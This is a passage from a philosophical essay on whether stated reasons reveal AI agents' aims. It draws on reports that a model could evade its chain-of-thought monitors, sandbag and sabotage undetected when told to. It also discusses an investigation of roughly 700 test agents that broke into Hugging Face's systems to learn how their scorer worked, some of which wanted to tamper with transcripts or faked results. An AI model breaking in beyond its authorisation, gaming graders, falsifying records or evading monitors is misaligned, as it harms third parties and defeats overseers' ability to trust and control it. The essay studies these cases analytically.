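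People also give reasons that are not the ones they acted on. A man may say he missed a party because he was tired, although he would have gone if his former wife had not been invited. We conclude that he had a different reason for staying at home, not that he had none. Some of the experiments support a similar conclusion about models. A model that agrees with the professor but explains its answer in terms of chemistry may have acted on the professor's opinion, if it acts for reasons at all.

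The model that tends to answer "yes" is different, because its tendency causes its answers but is not a reason for them. The tendency is like the face at the window that made a man jump in Anscombe's example, except that the man could say what made him jump, while the model gives an argument about rivers instead. Unfaithful reasoning can therefore hide either a different reason or the absence of any reason, and finding that a model's explanation is false does not show which.

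### Reasoning that a model can control

In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers helped write a paper on monitoring AI agents through their written reasoning. Gizmodo reports that they considered the method valuable but "fragile". On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the most important things to know about the launch.

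The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the document published with Astra as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Monitorability is roughly how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading what the model writes. *Lie to Me* distinguishes it from faithfulness, because everything in a chain of thought may be true and may have affected the result, while the chain still omits the one fact a monitor needed.

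OpenAI also found that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its own chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The trade publication Forkast puts this control at 16.1 per cent for Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage.

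These results mostly show what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI found that it was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. OpenAI also saw no evidence that the model hides its reasoning inside innocent-looking text. But the results make a written reason weaker evidence than it was. They also make it harder to judge agency from stated reasons, because the ability to withhold reasons may make a model seem more like an agent while making its answers less informative. Similarly, a person who can keep her reasons to herself is at least as much an agent as one who blurts them out, though we learn less by asking her.

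OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also discusses "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and not only about its task. A revision of 9 September stresses that OpenAI measures this reasoning only when the model puts it into words. A lower figure for a later model could therefore mean that the model thought less about its graders, or only that it wrote about them less.

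### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three agreed to answer seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and whether they worked together. One question was about the agents' reasoning and how it changed.

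An automatic scorer would decide whether each agent had passed its task, so the agents might have been trying to steal answers or to find out how the scorer worked. Either aim could explain the same act. For example, an agent that looked for records of other agents' attempts might have wanted a solution to copy, or clues about how the scorer had judged those attempts.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". They had other AI agents read the records, including chains of thought, of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and label every motive they found.

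| Motive found in the agent's record | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or other agents' records | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Resetting the software used in the task | 25 |
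| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two labels, so these labels barely distinguish the two descriptions. The analysis also assigned each agent a main motive, which was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents in the smaller group may have wanted the records for something other than a solution, so the share seeking solutions could be lower than 30 per cent.

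The agents already had a way to produce the answer that the scorer would look for, and this is better evidence than the percentages. They had found it within hours of starting to exchange messages, but they thought it was useless by itself because they believed that the scorer would also read the record of what they had done and fail any agent that had got the answer in the wrong way. Many were also very confident that their own task was impossible to do as intended, and the test's developers estimate that this was true of about 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks. An agent in this position has little reason to steal an answer and a good reason to find out how to get the scorer to accept the one it has.

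This resembles Ward and colleagues' test of guaranteeing an outcome, although nobody arranged it here. The agents already had the answer but kept looking, which counts against the view that they wanted the answer.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not implemented the check on how agents got their answers, so the agents could have passed with the answer they already had. Davidson's account allows the belief in a primary reason to be false. Here the primary reason would be a favourable attitude towards passing and a belief that passing required fooling a scorer that read their records. Without that belief, much of what the agents did would seem pointless.

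Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no definite idea of how the attack would help, but hoped to find something interesting to share. One agent that became an important coordinator reasoned that other agents' logs "could have novel exploration" even if all their attempts had failed. Such a search is still intentional, just as someone who looks through a drawer in case it holds something useful is searching on purpose, though he can say very little about what he is looking for.

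The 25 agents that seemed to be carrying out an assignment or a share of the work are harder to classify. Anscombe admitted that "because I was told to" can fall between giving a reason and reporting a cause. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate with each other in some cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests. In Malle's terms, that training would be part of the history behind their reasons. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, though The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced it.

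The agents often recognised that nobody had asked for what they were doing. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, no agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of its task. So an agent asked why it was exceeding its instructions could not honestly answer, "I did not know I was doing that." But an agent can know that it is exceeding its instructions without aiming to, and almost all the stated motives were about passing the test or helping others pass. One agent judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part, which is the kind of refusal van Lier had asked about.

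### How good the evidence of motives is

The finding depends on what the agents wrote. At least 20 per cent of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with the transcripts of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked results from small trials. If the agents had also falsified their reasoning, the labels would be of little use.

However, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents did not seem interested in altering their chains of thought. One wondered whether anyone was recording its thoughts. In the observed cases, the agents wanted to falsify transcripts to trick the scorer, not people. They apparently did not expect the scorer to read their reasoning, so they had little reason to disguise it. This makes their stated aims more believable than if the agents had been writing for a reader they hoped to deceive.

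Another source of doubt is that AI agents did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, and other instances of Sol made up about 5 per cent of the attackers. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied. They worry that this may have made their picture of the agents too charitable. Such a bias seems more likely to affect whether an act was judged deceptive than which of two ways of cheating an agent was judged to have intended, since neither is flattering.

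The course of the attack does not provide independent evidence for one description over the other. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after the agents found nothing that would help them trick the scorer, as one would expect if tricking it had been their aim. But many of their runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended at about the same time, which could also explain the fall.

### What the question about aims added

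Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had learned to communicate, divided up the work and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators could have established this by recording only what the agents did. Without knowing what the agents were after, they would have had enough reason to stop them, separate them more securely and help Hugging Face repair the damage. They could also have concluded that the agents could achieve things together that none of them was likely to achieve alone.

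The question about aims matters more for preventing the next incident. If the agents mainly wanted answers, guarding the answers better might have changed very little, even though it is the obvious precaution, because the agents already had a way to produce them. If they wanted to understand the scorer, it may help more to remove impossible tasks and prevent false beliefs about how the scorer works. The two descriptions also lead to different predictions. An agent that steals answers should lose interest in a test that has none, whereas an agent that tries to work out how someone is judging it could do so in any test.

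A functionalist can reply that the investigators learned all this by studying functions. They looked at what the agents wrote, what the agents did next and how they behaved once they had an answer. On Köhler's view of intentions, this is also a way to find out what the agents intended. The reply is good but incomplete, because a list of functions performed, such as "searches other agents' records", does not distinguish the two aims. The investigators had to ask what the search was for before they knew which further facts to look for.

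Functions are usually easier to establish than intentions because investigators can rerun the system. Google, for example, could rerun the Mountain View collision in a simulator. But about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of a research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not run it. They could not give one group of agents a full description of the scorer and another a set of solutions, and then see which group stopped searching. They had to rely on the reasons the agents had written down at the time and the record of what the agents did.

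The investigators could answer the question about aims without deciding whether the agents had real beliefs or desires. Barandiaran and Almendros could accept the finding about the scorer and still deny that a language model is an agent, as long as they read "the agents wanted to understand the scorer" as a claim about what guided the models' behaviour. The evidence for the finding would be the same.

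The investigators also did not deal with functions and aims entirely one after the other. They could choose 100 agents from the busiest hour only because they had worked out roughly when each agent joined the attack from records of the agents' actions. But the explanation for why the agents kept searching when they already had the answer came from their written reasoning.
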